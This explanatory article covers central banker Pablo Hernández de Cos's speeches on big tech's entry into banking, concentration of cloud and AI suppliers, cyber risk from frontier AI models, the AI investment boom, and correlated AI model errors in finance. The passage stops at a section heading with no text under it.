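# Pablo Hernández de Cos on big tech, reliance on a few technology providers, and the risks of digital finance

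## Hernández de Cos, the Basel Committee and big tech's entry into banking

Pablo Hernández de Cos is a Spanish economist and central banker. Since 1 July 2025 he has been General Manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution owned by central banks that hosts several of the bodies that write international financial rules. His term is five years, according to the BIS's *Biographical note* (2026). He was governor of the Banco de España, Spain's central bank, from June 2018 to June 2024, according to *Pablo Hernández de Cos*, a profile by Bruegel, the Brussels think tank where he worked between the two jobs. In speeches since 2019 he has repeatedly discussed how digital technology affects banks. Much of what he has said concerns "big tech", meaning very large technology companies that offer financial services, supply technology to financial firms, or both.

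For most of his time as governor he also chaired the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the body of central banks and supervisors that sets global standards for banks. The Basel Committee (2019) announced his appointment on 7 March 2019, and Erik Thedéen of Sweden's central bank succeeded him on 11 June 2024. The chair runs the meetings, guides the work programme and speaks for the Committee in public, but under the charter of the Basel Committee (2018), the Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. Members decide by consensus and commit to putting the standards into their domestic rules, which can be stricter than the Committee's minimum. In a Prague speech, *Trust, digitalisation and banking* (2022), Hernández de Cos called this arrangement "soft law" and said that it depends on members trusting one another. He said in that speech, as in others,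 that the views were his own, so they are not the Committee's position.

Microprudential supervision is about the safety of each bank, while macroprudential supervision is about the stability of the financial system as a whole. A bank that loses its payment customers to a phone company has a microprudential problem. If every bank loses the same income within a few years, or if they all come to depend on the same outside firm, the problem is macroprudential, and a supervisor who checks banks one at a time may miss it. In *Participation in the roundtable "Regulating fintech"*, a speech to Latin American central bank governors in April 2019, Hernández de Cos (2019) addressed the macroprudential question first, asking whether new technology could link financial firms in ways that help shocks spread.

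### The Frankfurt speech and the five scenarios

He gave a fuller account of big tech as a rival to banks in *Financial technology* (2019), a speech delivered in Frankfurt on 19 November. It draws on a BIS description of how these companies grow through data, network effects and interwoven activities. On an online marketplace, for example, each transaction produces data about buyers and sellers. The company uses the data to improve its services and add new ones, such as loans to merchants whose sales it can see. Better services attract more users, who make the platform more useful to others (the network effect) and produce more data. Because the marketplace, payment service and lending arm share data, a gain in one helps the rest. Large banks also have many customers and products, but he judged that they had so far been less effective at creating this loop.

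In April he had listed further advantages of big tech companies, including strong capital, cheap funding and a very large existing customer base. He had also warned that banks might lose access to the databases most useful for predicting whether a customer will repay.

Decent evidence supports the part of this that concerns data. Caballero, Doerr and colleagues (2025) report in *How far can digital innovation improve credit to small firms* that the internal ratings of Mercado Libre, an Argentine big tech, predict late payment better than the local credit bureau's score. Almost a third of its borrowers would not have qualified for a loan from a traditional bank. It is much less clear that this lending displaces banks. Small firms that borrow from a big tech or a fintech (a smaller technology firm that specialises in finance) build up a credit history and then become more likely to get a bank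 loan. So far, the two kinds of credit seem to complement each other.

Hernández de Cos used five scenarios that the Basel Committee had published in 2018 to describe how far banks could be displaced. The scenarios differ in who holds the customer relationship, and in who provides the service and takes the risk. More than one can occur at once.

| Scenario | Who deals with the customer | What happens to existing banks |
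|---|---|---|
| Better bank | The existing bank | They modernise and keep both the customer and the core services |
| New bank | A new bank with digital technology from the start, such as Bunq or WeBank | They do not survive, and the new banks replace them |
| Distributed bank | Many specialised firms that plug into a shared digital interface, such as mobile wallets | They keep enough of a niche to survive |
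| Relegated bank | A fintech or big tech platform | They supply standardised functions, such as processing and risk management, behind the platform |
| Disintermediated bank | Individual providers, as in peer-to-peer lending | They become irrelevant, because customers no longer need a bank's balance sheet |

Big tech matters most in the "relegated bank" scenario. Hernández de Cos added that the whole financial hierarchy could be reversed, with banks subordinate to big techs' payment services. He also said that these were "clearly hypothetical scenarios at this stage". He noted that new credit from fintech and big tech firms had grown tenfold in three years, to more than $500 billion in 2017, but was still only about 0.5% of total credit at the end of that year.

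If $500 billion is 0.5% of the total, the total is around $100 trillion, which looks like all outstanding credit rather than one year's new loans, so the newcomers' share of new lending was probably higher. Still, later figures do not suggest that they were taking over lending. BIS economists estimated fintech and big tech credit at $795 billion in 2019, $572 billion of it from big tech, according to Central Banking's *BIS paper delves into new fintech database*. Caballero and colleagues put new big tech loans in emerging economies at 0.05% of GDP in the same year. China is the big exception, at 8% of GDP in 2023.

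Big techs in Europe have mostly stayed out of banking itself. The *2025 Joint ESA stocktaking of BigTechs' direct financial services activities* (2025), by the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) for banking, insurance and securities markets, covered 13 big tech groups. Eleven had subsidiaries providing financial services in the EU, mainly payments, electronic money and insurance sales. Only one subsidiary was licensed as a credit institution, the EU's term for a bank, and no subsidiary had gained a new licence of any kind since 2023.

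This evidence doesn't quite test the fear of relegation, though. A relegated bank still makes loans and carries them on its books, but it has lost the customer relationship. If a technology company runs the app and does the credit scoring while a bank puts up the money, the loan appears in the statistics as a bank loan. Caballero and colleagues describe a growing number of such partnerships. Big tech's low share of credit is therefore good evidence against the "new bank" and "disintermediated bank" scenarios, but weak evidence against relegation, the scenario Hernández de Cos stressed.

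### Rules for activities or rules for groups

Hernández de Cos responded to competition from outside banking by arguing that supervision should follow the activity, whatever the firm calls itself. In April 2019 he described a principle of neutrality, under which similar risks from similar activities should face the same rules, whoever the provider. This idea is usually summarised as "same activity, same risk, same regulation". In Prague in 2022 he pointed out that his own committee's name refers to "Banking Supervision, and not Bank Supervision". He argued that people trust banks, much as they trust aircraft, partly because regulators and inspectors oversee them. That trust depends on holding every firm that provides banking services to the relevant requirements.

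The principle of applying the same rule to the same activity is attractive because a firm should not be able to escape the rules on deposits by calling deposits something else. But Hernández de Cos conceded in 2019 that the principle is hard to apply. Technology breaks a financial service into steps that different firms carry out. Some firms do a single narrow step, while others combine finance with unrelated business. Applying the principle therefore requires deciding where an activity begins and ends.

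Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, also note that people who use such slogans often mean different things by them. They define activity-based regulation as rules that constrain one activity directly and on its own, and entity-based regulation as rules that constrain a combination of activities at the level of the firm. Most bank regulation is entity-based, for good reason. A bank is fragile because it takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, lends the money out for years, and does both with little capital of its own. A rule about deposits alone or loans alone would miss the risk of combining them. They argue that regulators should constrain an activity if it can break down while the firms that perform it stay healthy, and constrain a firm if its collapse would take the activity down with it. They favour using both approaches,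 since each covers some of the other's weaknesses.

By these definitions, the Prague argument is not purely activity-based, because holding anyone who does banking to a bank's requirements brings in rules on whole firms. The gap is in the treatment of big tech groups that do a good deal of finance without becoming banks.

Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Big tech regulation*, argue for rules on big tech groups. They note that many big techs already comply with activity rules through subsidiaries that hold the necessary licences. However, a payments licence normally binds only the company that holds it and does not usually restrict what else the group may do. For example, a group might have a licensed payments company, a lending arm that needs no licence and an online shop, all running on the same servers and customer database. One authority would check the payments company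 and perhaps another would check the loan terms. If the servers failed, all three businesses would stop at once, and neither authority would have been responsible for overseeing the whole group.

They describe two remedies. Under "segregation", the group must put its financial business into a separate structure, with limits on the data and systems that structure shares with the rest of the group. Under "inclusion", the group can stay integrated, but its parent company falls into a new regulatory category with requirements on governance, conduct and operational resilience (the ability to keep critical services running through a disruption). Capital requirements would be secondary, because most of the dangers come from the group's conduct and the dependence between its parts, which extra capital does little to reduce.

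Others at the BIS had reached similar views. Fernando Restoy, a co-author of that paper, had already argued for more entity-based rules in *Fintech regulation* (2021). MLex's *Big Tech's entry into financial sector poses threats that should be tracked* quotes Agustín Carstens, who was General Manager before Hernández de Cos, as saying that a "piecemeal activity-by-activity approach" could hardly deal with the risks.

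There are difficulties on this side too, since a big tech group operates in dozens of countries and no single authority has the power to supervise all of it. Competition and data protection authorities, which have their own aims, also oversee some of its risks. Big tech may not be the most urgent case, either. In *Neo-conglomerates and EU regulatory perimeter challenges*, a 2026 European Central Bank staff paper, Athanassiou, Czák-Ludwig and Di Gabriele propose an EU regime under which large non-bank groups would gather their financial business in one supervised holding company. They observe that the groups they have in mind, such as large payment firms and finance apps, currently seem more important to the financial system than big techs. They find that the EU still has no group-wide supervision for either, and that authorities rely on persuasion, one-off data requests and guidance to the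 groups' licensed partners.

Hernández de Cos addressed the dispute over entity-based and activity-based regulation in *International cooperation in a world of digitalisation* (November 2022). Citing Borio and his co-authors, he said the choice is "not necessarily binary" and can be much subtler than people often present it. The remark leaves room for rules on whole groups, but he did not say which rules he would want, or for which companies. The Committee could not have done much on its own in any case. Ehrentraud and colleagues explain that its standards apply to a bank and up to the holding company of its banking group, but not necessarily to a commercial parent above that. In April 2024, in the last weeks of his chairmanship, the Committee published revised core principles under which a supervisor who learns of bank-like activity outside the rules should alert the responsible authority.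 This duty to report does not itself give the supervisor power to act.

The advocates of group-wide rules seem to have the better argument on big tech. The 2019 speech itself attributed these companies' strength to the way their activities reinforce one another, and rules that treat each activity separately cannot address that. The neutrality principle is still useful for entrants that offer a single service.

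### The 2026 warning about the AI investment boom

By September 2026 Hernández de Cos was running the BIS and had another concern about the same companies. In a speech in Mumbai, *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, he said that the five largest big techs were set to spend over a trillion dollars on AI-related capital investment across 2025 and 2026 (Hernández de Cos, 2026). In 2019 he had counted strong capital and cheap funding among big techs' advantages over banks. Now the largest firms were investing more than their cash flows could cover and borrowing the difference, increasingly through private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and similar lenders rather than from banks or the public bond market.

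He was also uneasy about "circular financing", in which chip makers and big data-centre operators buy stakes in AI companies, which then commit to buying chips and computing power from them. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that then orders $10 billion of its chips. The developer looks well funded and the chip maker's sales look strong, though no outside customer has paid for anything. If demand for the developer's products falls short, the chip maker loses both an investment and a customer. Hernández de Cos said that these links are hard to observe and sometimes hard to value.

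He argued that competition makes the danger worse, because firms are in an arms race and each may invest more than makes sense for the industry as a whole. He compared the boom with the canals of the 1830s, the British railways of the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom years. In each case the technology was important, but investors put in more than the returns could justify, and the correction hurt the wider economy. He said a fall in share prices could cut consumption more sharply than in the past, because households now hold more of their wealth in shares. It would also cause losses abroad, because US companies make up a large part of world stock markets. Three months earlier, at the BIS annual meeting, he had also described a credit channel in *Strengthening foundations for the future* (2026). If the spending stops, borrowers along the AI supply chain may struggle to service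 their debts, and lenders may suddenly reprice credit risk.

He did not predict a crash. "I do not say that this is where the AI boom must lead," he told the Mumbai audience, and he asked only for "some caution". His evidence seems to support about that much. The four booms he cited show that a good technology can still ruin its investors, but he picked them because they ended badly, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a bust is. The speech also gives no figure for how much of the new debt banks hold, so it is hard to judge whether they would take large losses directly or suffer mainly through weaker households and markets.

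This is exposure to big tech's finances, which is a different risk from reliance on big tech's services. A bank that buys nothing from a technology company can still lose money if the company defaults on its bonds or the company's suppliers default on their loans. If a bank relies on the company's cloud service, an outage can leave it unable to serve its customers, even if it holds none of that debt and the company is financially healthy. Capital and lending limits help with the first risk but do very little for the second, which requires some other way to keep the bank's systems running. The five scenarios of 2019 cover neither risk because they are about who serves the customer, and a "better bank" that has kept all its customers could face both.

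## Dependence on a few technology providers, and cyber risk

Hernández de Cos argues that banks buy essential services from outside firms, and that few firms supply them, above all in cloud computing, where a bank rents computing power and storage on a provider's machines. He says some of these firms have become single points of failure, meaning that if one breaks down, everything that depends on it stops. An incident at one of them can therefore hit the whole sector at once. He set this out most fully in Bilbao in April 2024, in *Cyber risk and its implications for financial stability* (2024), adding that "even unintentional" incidents could have this effect.

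Hernández de Cos had already warned in Frankfurt in 2019 that an IT failure could grow into a crisis for the whole system, especially where services come from "one or a few dominant players". He repeated the warning almost word for word in November 2022. By then he was also concerned about "fourth parties", the suppliers of a bank's suppliers, with which the bank usually has no contract.

The third step needs the most care. *Cyber risk* (2024), a special feature by Banco de España staff published the same spring, notes that three companies hold more than 60% of the cloud market. It argues that the simultaneous failure of all three would harm the whole system, and that the three are "therefore single points of failure". That doesn't follow, because three separate firms failing together is much rarer than one of them failing. To show that one provider is a single point of failure, you would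 need to know more than its market share. You would need to know which bank services would stop if it went down, and how quickly banks could run them somewhere else.

The point about accidents has better support. According to the Banco de España, only about 22% of the incidents reported across all sectors to the EU's cybersecurity agency between 2013 and 2023 were malicious. The rest came from causes such as system failures and human error. Most of these accidents did little damage, though, and malicious incidents tended to do more.

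### Are large providers safer than banks' own systems?

One objection is that a large cloud provider employs more and better engineers than most banks can, so its systems should fail less often. An invented example (not his) helps show how far this addresses the concern about relying on a few providers. Suppose ten banks run separate systems, each with an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day. Then all ten move to a single provider with a 0.1% chance of failing. In the last row of the table, five banks use one such provider and five use another.

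| Arrangement | Expected bank outages per day | Chance that three or more banks are down together | Chance that all ten are down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate systems | 0.1 | 0.011% | Practically nil |
| One shared provider | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two providers, five banks each | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.0001% |

Moving to the same provider cuts each bank's expected outages from one every 100 days to one every 1,000, so a supervisor who checks banks one at a time would have good reason to approve all ten moves. But all ten banks now go down together about once every three years, which was practically impossible before.

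Whether a shared provider is better depends on how much worse it is for all ten banks to fail together. In the example, separate systems lead to a single-bank outage about every ten days, while a shared provider leads to a total outage every 1,000 days. The shared provider is therefore worse only if a total outage does more than 100 times the harm of a single bank's outage, or more than ten times the harm per bank. That seems unlikely for an outage of an hour. It is much more plausible for one lasting several days, because customers could not fall back on an account at another bank, and firms could not pay wages or suppliers.

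The example overstates the risk of a shared provider relative to banks' own systems in two ways. First, banks' own systems do not fail entirely independently, because many banks run the same operating systems and other common software. Hernández de Cos listed a fault in widely used software among the events that could become systemic. Second, a provider's outage may not affect every customer.

The two-provider row suggests that the danger comes more from concentration than from outsourcing. Banks keep the whole gain in reliability, and the chance of a total outage falls to one in a million, although a simultaneous outage at five banks becomes more likely. The split works only if the two providers fail independently. Fourth parties matter because, if both providers rely on the same supplier, the banks share a weakness that they can't see in their own contracts.

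So the objection is right about the average bank and probably about most days. But it doesn't answer the macroprudential worry about the rare day when there is no other bank to turn to.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

The most widely repeated figure is that the top three providers supply 44% of the third-party AI models that UK financial firms use, up from 18% in 2022. This is the usual version, given for example by Rodríguez Fernández (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*, a paper for the Spanish research foundation Funcas. The figure comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms that it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator.

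The survey asked each firm to list its top three providers of cloud services, models and data. The 44% is the share of all model-provider mentions that went to the three most frequently named providers. A provider that supplies one chatbot counts as much as one whose models run all of a bank's fraud checks. The increase since 2022 is large enough to suggest that firms are converging on the same suppliers, but the figure doesn't show how much of the firms' work depends on those suppliers.

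The same measure gave 73% for cloud, somewhat lower than in 2022, and 33% for data, up from 25%. Over the same two years, the share of AI uses supplied by outside firms rose from 17% to a third. Respondents rated 62% of these uses as low in importance to their business and 16% as high. A failure at a leading AI model provider in late 2024 would therefore have been a nuisance for most UK firms, whose dependence on cloud providers was older and more concentrated.

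These figures are two years old, and AI use has moved fast. In its 2026 reply to a parliamentary inquiry, the Bank of England said it would run a fourth edition of the survey that year. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) give some idea of firms' concerns. Members of the group, which brings together the authorities and industry, discussed how little firms can see of the design of the models they buy and how little control they have over updates, which vendors often make at short notice. Such an update could cause the kind of unintentional incident Hernández de Cos had in mind, since it would reach many customers at about the same time.

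Rodríguez Fernández puts Amazon's share of the world cloud market at about 30%, Microsoft's at 21% and Google's at 13%. These shares cover all kinds of customers, so they don't show how many banks keep their payment systems or customer accounts with each provider, which a bank supervisor would most want to know.

There is less evidence on what happens to banks when a shared provider fails. The best evidence comes from Kotidis and Schreft's 2025 study in the *Journal of Finance* of an attack on an outside technology provider. According to the Banco de España's *Implicaciones para la estabilidad financiera de la disrupción tecnológica* (2026), they found that such attacks can disrupt payments and strain liquidity, the ready money banks need to meet payments as they fall due. This supports the claim that trouble at a supplier can become a financial problem for its customers.

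The figure for an attack on a single bank is firmer. In November 2023, ransomware at ICBC, a large Chinese bank, disrupted the settlement of more than $9 billion in assets backed by US Treasury debt, according to Rodríguez Fernández. But both cases were attacks, so the argument about accidental failures at cloud providers still rests mostly on reasoning about how the systems connect.

### The AI supply chain

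In Mumbai in September 2026, Hernández de Cos described AI as a supply chain with five layers: chips, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and the applications people use. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other firms can build on. He said that most of the chain has high fixed costs and economies of scale and scope, which together favour a few very large firms.

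A company must pay high fixed costs before it has any customers, which favours large companies because they can spread the cost over more users. Gambacorta (2025), in *Inteligencia artificial y estabilidad financiera*, cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A cost of $100 million comes to $100 per user with a million users, but $1 with 100 million. A smaller rival with an equally good model would have to charge more or lose money. There are also economies of scope across products, since a company that already owns data centres can both rent them out and use them for its own models.

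Leonardo Gambacorta, a BIS economist, gives figures for several of the layers. Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for the graphics processors that train and run AI models. Three firms have about two thirds of the cloud market. The model layer is more competitive, with more than 300 models from 14 companies, although GPT-4 alone took 69% of generative AI revenue in 2023. That figure is out of date, and Gambacorta points to competition from developers such as DeepSeek, which have trained models more cheaply.

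For a bank's day-to-day operations, the high market share of cloud providers is probably more worrying than that of chip makers, even though the chip share is higher. Customers would notice within minutes if a cloud provider stopped working, whereas banks would feel a halt in chip deliveries slowly, because the chips already in data centres would keep working.

Because of these layers, a bank can also be more dependent on a few providers than its list of suppliers suggests. It might buy a customer-service tool, a fraud detector and a document reader from three small companies. If all three products run on the same foundation model, or on different models in the same cloud, a single failure there could disrupt all three. The largest companies make this shared dependence more likely because they operate at several layers at once, as Hernández de Cos noted in Mumbai.

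He used the five layers to explain why some countries gain more from AI than others, and did not draw that conclusion about banks himself. Gambacorta makes the link to financial stability. But the trade-off Hernández de Cos described for countries applies to banks too. Building separate capacity makes a country more resilient but duplicates very large fixed costs. Giving every bank a second provider would likewise add resilience and duplicate fixed costs.

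### What capital can and cannot do

The Bilbao speech was mainly about cyber risk, which combines the likelihood of cyber incidents with their impact. Hernández de Cos said Spain's National Cryptology Centre had registered 107,777 incidents in 2023, up from 42,997 in 2019. Data leaks cost firms worldwide an average of $4.45 million in 2023, and financial firms an average of $5.9 million.

These numbers show that the problem is growing, but not that it is systemic. The Spanish count covers every sector, and such counts can rise partly because organisations report more. A loss of $5.9 million would be very small for a large bank. The case for treating cyber risk as a threat to financial stability therefore depends on rare events far larger than the average, and Hernández de Cos acknowledged at the end of the speech that authorities still need to measure them better.

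He gave several reasons why banks are exposed. Many run old software alongside new, sometimes because they merged with other banks and kept both sets of systems. This makes faults harder to control. Banks are also connected through payment and settlement systems and common suppliers, as well as loans. Insurance may compensate a bank after an attack, but it can't restart the bank's computers, and insurers had recently tightened their terms. He concluded that banks must accept that some incidents will get through and prepare to keep working and recover quickly. The Basel Committee's 2021 principles for operational resilience are based on the same assumption.

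This led him to ask how useful capital is. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners. It absorbs losses, so a bank with plenty of it can write off bad loans and carry on. In a ransomware attack, the attackers encrypt the bank's data and demand payment to unlock it. If they encrypt all the critical systems, the bank may be unable to tell customers what is in their accounts, however much capital it has. It survives only if it has the technical means to restore those systems.

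He still saw some use for financial tools. A well-capitalised bank can more easily pay for its recovery. Banks must also hold macroprudential buffers, which are extra capital that authorities can release in bad times. Releasing them after a serious incident could let banks keep lending while they absorb the losses. He also suggested that one of these buffers could vary between banks according to how much the rest of the system depends on their technology.

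A bank that cannot process payments after an incident may not receive money it is owed, and may run short of cash even though its assets are worth more than its debts. In that case, it makes sense for a central bank to lend to it until its systems recover. But someone must still be able to establish that the bank is solvent, and the bank must be able to pass the money on. A loan does little good if the incident has corrupted the bank's records or stopped its payment systems altogether.

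His preferred answer was "technological capital", meaning software, equipment, know-how and specialists. He thought that spending on these could probably give banks the same resilience as a given amount of financial capital, but more cheaply and effectively.

The first is a circuit-breaker, which suspends certain processes when a technological and a financial crisis happen together, to keep the trouble from spreading. It also stops legitimate business, and a badly judged halt could itself alarm customers. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that oversees the financial system as a whole, has worked on thresholds that might help here. He said they could take account of the number and value of the transactions affected, the length of the incident, and how many banks and countries it affects.

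The second is a shared data vault. In Sheltered Harbor, an arrangement backed by the main US banking associations, banks send encrypted copies of their data to shared facilities in an agreed format. If a bank loses its own systems, it can recover the data and process them on a separate platform. Because the format is agreed, the data can be read even if the bank's own software is broken.

His argument seems right for the case he chose, an attack that leaves a bank solvent but unable to operate. He didn't estimate how much technological capital would replace how much financial capital, and a general estimate seems hard to produce because financial capital covers the compensation a bank owes after an outage, while a vault helps it recover customers' balances. Shared facilities can also bring back the dependence on a few providers. If the recovery platform runs on the same cloud as the banks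 it protects, one failure could disable both.

### Frontier AI and bank security in 2026

In Bilbao, Hernández de Cos expected AI to help both attackers and defenders, by making fraud more convincing and by helping banks spot threats early and respond faster. Later, in Mumbai, he was more worried. He said that attackers need to find only one weakness while defenders must protect the entire system, and that AI "may therefore tilt the balance in favour of attackers".

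He took the point from *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a BIS staff paper he had commented on, so his view and the paper's are not independent. The title refers to Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that is very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos on the UK government's AI Security Institute's expert-level tests, which suggests that restricting one model gives defenders only a short head start.

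The asymmetry between attack and defence is much older than AI, so it does not by itself show that AI makes things worse. But Aldasoro and colleagues argue that if AI makes it cheaper to find and use one weakness, attackers can gain even when both sides adopt the tools at the same pace. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, warned their chief executives in a letter on 7 July, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. It called this a long-term shift. Banks with a complicated mix of old and new software are badly placed to respond because they need time to test a repair before they install it.

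The discovery of software flaws appears to be speeding up. Aldasoro and colleagues count about seven newly published critical flaws a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25, and almost 20 a day in the weeks after 1 April 2026. They caution that the count also reflects a growing software industry and more people looking for flaws. It also doesn't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because defenders know about the flaws that are published. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement.

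The paper's best argument for public action concerns shared suppliers. If a flaw in a common program would cost each of ten banks $1 million, and finding it costs $3 million, no single bank would pay for the search, though together they would save $7 million. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore favour coordinated scanning and information-sharing, early access to the best models for defenders, and joint exercises that include cloud providers. When many banks use one supplier, a single repair can protect them all, an advantage of concentration that Hernández de Cos's argument leaves out.

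The Banco de España is less sure that attackers will gain the advantage, and in spring 2026 it called the balance uncertain. It said that to cause a systemic crisis, attacks would have to be simultaneous, severe and prolonged, and hit several banks or a technology provider that much of the sector uses. They would also have to destroy confidence in a large enough group of institutions or financial products. Isolated attacks would be unlikely to do this, but it thought that frequent serious incidents could weaken banks more slowly by raising their security spending and borrowing costs.

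European authorities still became more alarmed over the following months. The ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its warning *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), published on the same day as the ECB's letter. But the ESRB also thinks frontier AI models are likely to strengthen cyber resilience eventually, according to a notice from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, also titled *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026). Both views can be right if attackers can use a new model at once, while banks need months or years to repair the flaws it finds.

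The ECB wanted banks to shorten that period. It asked them to fix known weaknesses quickly and submit action plans by 31 October 2026, according to *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a notice from the Austrian regulator, the FMA. Banks can do much of this work themselves, but they have to wait for cloud providers to repair flaws in the providers' own software.

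## AI models, correlated errors and herding

An AI model can run without a technical fault and still give wrong answers. In Prague in September 2022, Hernández de Cos read out a list of five risks that digitalisation poses to banks, including competition from digital-only rivals and the cost of IT systems. He then said that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020, had written the list from a few simple prompts. The list could pass as part of a central banker's speech, but when prompted about Eurofi, the conference's host, the same model produced a paragraph about a "top-quality, reliable and affordable car".

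GPT-3 is now several generations old, and its mistakes are no guide to what models get wrong in 2026. But the example still shows how hard a model's mistakes can be to spot. Both passages read equally well, so someone who had never heard of Eurofi could not have told that the second was false.

Hernández de Cos then discussed "explainability", meaning whether people can understand why a model gives the answers it does. A traditional credit scorecard adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments, so a loan officer can see what each fact contributed. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one fact can depend on many others. A missed payment might count heavily against a salaried employee and hardly at all against a hotel owner in the off season. This difference may be justified, but it makes it harder to check whether the model works for a reason that will continue to hold.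 For example, a model might give high scores to borrowers in one town because a factory there pays well. A lender that knows this can reconsider the scores when the factory closes, while one that knows only that past scores were accurate will not discover the problem until borrowers default.

Hernández de Cos also warned that a model's output depends on the quality of its data. For example, a bank's records show whether accepted applicants repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have, so a model can learn the bank's past prejudices. Outsourcing makes such problems harder to spot, though he stressed that the bank remains responsible.

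Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, describes explainability as limited but improving in the most advanced models, and still insufficient for many regulatory requirements. Poor explainability could also affect the whole financial system. The ESRB's scientific committee warned in a December 2025 report that opaque AI can trigger runs when users discover a flaw or see unexpected behaviour (ESRB, 2025). If customers learn that one bank's model is badly wrong and can't tell whether other banks use something similar, they may withdraw money from those banks too.

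### Models that have not been through a crisis

Hernández de Cos also warned in Prague that AI models have limits in anticipating and reacting to unprecedented events. In a footnote, he gave the example of the 2019 terrorist attack in Christchurch, which the attacker broadcast live on Facebook. The company's automatic detection missed the video. Facebook explained that the system would have needed large amounts of data on this kind of content, and that such events are "thankfully rare". Financial crises are also rare, so models may have too little data on them as well.

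He applied this to the financial system as a whole in *Managing AI in banking*, a speech in Washington on 17 April 2024. He said nobody had yet seen how AI performs across a full financial cycle, the long swing in credit and property prices from boom to bust, and that it could be some time before anyone did. "Left unchecked", he warned, AI models "could potentially amplify future banking crises". Central Banking's *Banks’ AI models are flawed* quotes some of his reasons. He said the models rely on past events and "fail to capture human behavioural dynamics in times of stress", and he called the risk of misspecification (building a model on wrong assumptions) "incredibly high".

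A lending model could amplify a crisis. Few borrowers default in a boom, so data from those years make lending look safe and the model approves more loans. The extra credit pushes up house prices, which makes existing loans look safer still, because a borrower in trouble can sell at a profit. When prices turn, defaults rise, the model approves fewer loans, and the shortage of credit pushes prices down further. Human lenders have done the same many times without AI, so AI would make the problem worse only if it made lenders react faster or more alike.

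The pandemic wasn't much of a test for AI models because governments and central banks gave large-scale support. In *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks* (2026), a speech in Geneva in March, Hernández de Cos partly credited this support with getting banks through the pandemic. Models that did well in those years may do badly when less help is available. Adrian (2026) told the ECB's forum in Sintra that the real test of AI lending "will come through the cycle".

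This is hard to fix by collecting more data, as Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) explain. Machine learning works best when similar events happen many times and the goal is clear. A card company sees many frauds and can usually establish afterwards which payments were fraudulent. Financial crises are rare and each is different, and the authorities' objectives in a crisis are unclear and can change. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) add that data that would reveal a growing weakness tend to arrive too late. Before 2008, nobody had collected the data that mattered most, and the law prevented authorities from combining much of what did exist.

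This is a good argument against relying on AI to predict crises, but a weaker argument that AI is worse than what it replaces. A committee of experienced bankers can't see missing data either, and plenty of such committees failed in 2008. The Washington speech's point about human behaviour also seems to apply more to models that learn only from loan records than to large language models, whose training text includes many accounts of past panics. It is unknown whether training on those accounts leads to better decisions in the next panic.

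Too much trust in AI may be a bigger danger than ignorance. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list "overreliance and excessive trust" among five features of AI that could increase systemic risk. If a model performs well through ten calm years, a bank has good reason to rely on it and to stop paying for staff who could challenge it. The bank would then have the least human judgement when the model was most likely to fail. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to spread "by stealth" and gradually take on more important decisions because it is cheaper and works better, even if authorities would prefer caution.

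### Three ways for firms to go wrong together

A bank's supervisor can deal with a bad model at that bank, but the problem could also spread across firms. In Geneva, Hernández de Cos said that AI can amplify "correlated behaviours", especially when firms' models learn from similar data or pursue similar objectives. In times of stress, this can speed up herding and procyclical adjustments, which are reactions that strengthen a boom or a bust.

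Discussions of AI often run together three reasons why firms might go wrong at the same time.

| Cause | Example | Could it happen if firms could not see what others did? |
|---|---|---|
| Herding: each firm follows what others do | A bank cuts a company's credit because two rivals have done so | No |
| Correlated models: the models share data, design or aims | Two lenders use credit records from the same boom years and both underestimate defaults | Yes |
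| A shared supplier: firms depend on the same outside company | A faulty update disrupts every customer's fraud checks | Yes |

A shared supplier often leads to correlated models, but not always. Two banks that rent computers from the same cloud company may run completely different models, and two banks with rival suppliers may use models trained on the same credit bureau's files. The market shares of AI and cloud providers therefore don't measure how correlated the errors in banks' models are. According to Rodríguez Fernández, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, also counts market correlations and dependence on third parties as separate vulnerabilities.

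Similar objectives alone can make firms sell together, even if they have different data and never watch one another. Suppose ten investment firms each take the sensible precaution of limiting a typical day's loss to $10 million. When prices move by about 1% a day, each can hold $1 billion of shares. If daily movements rise to 2%, each must cut its holding to $500 million, so together they sell $5 billion. If those sales push daily movements up to 2.5%, each can hold only $400 million, and together they must sell another $1 billion.

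Computers could disrupt markets long before generative AI. Adrian notes that models already drive a large share of trading in liquid markets such as shares and foreign exchange. In a table of risks in asset management, Gambacorta lists flash crashes (sudden, very brief collapses in prices) under traditional analytics and adds "model herding" only for machine learning. The question is therefore whether AI makes firms' decisions more alike than they already were.

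Hernández de Cos also warned in Geneva that AI-powered trading may lead to collusion. This is a separate concern from correlated errors, because firms collude for profit but lose money when they make the same mistakes. Six months later in Mumbai, he named two threats to financial stability, cyber risk and the AI investment boom, and did not mention correlated models. He may consider them less urgent, although one speech about the wider economy is weak evidence of that.

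### How much correlation matters

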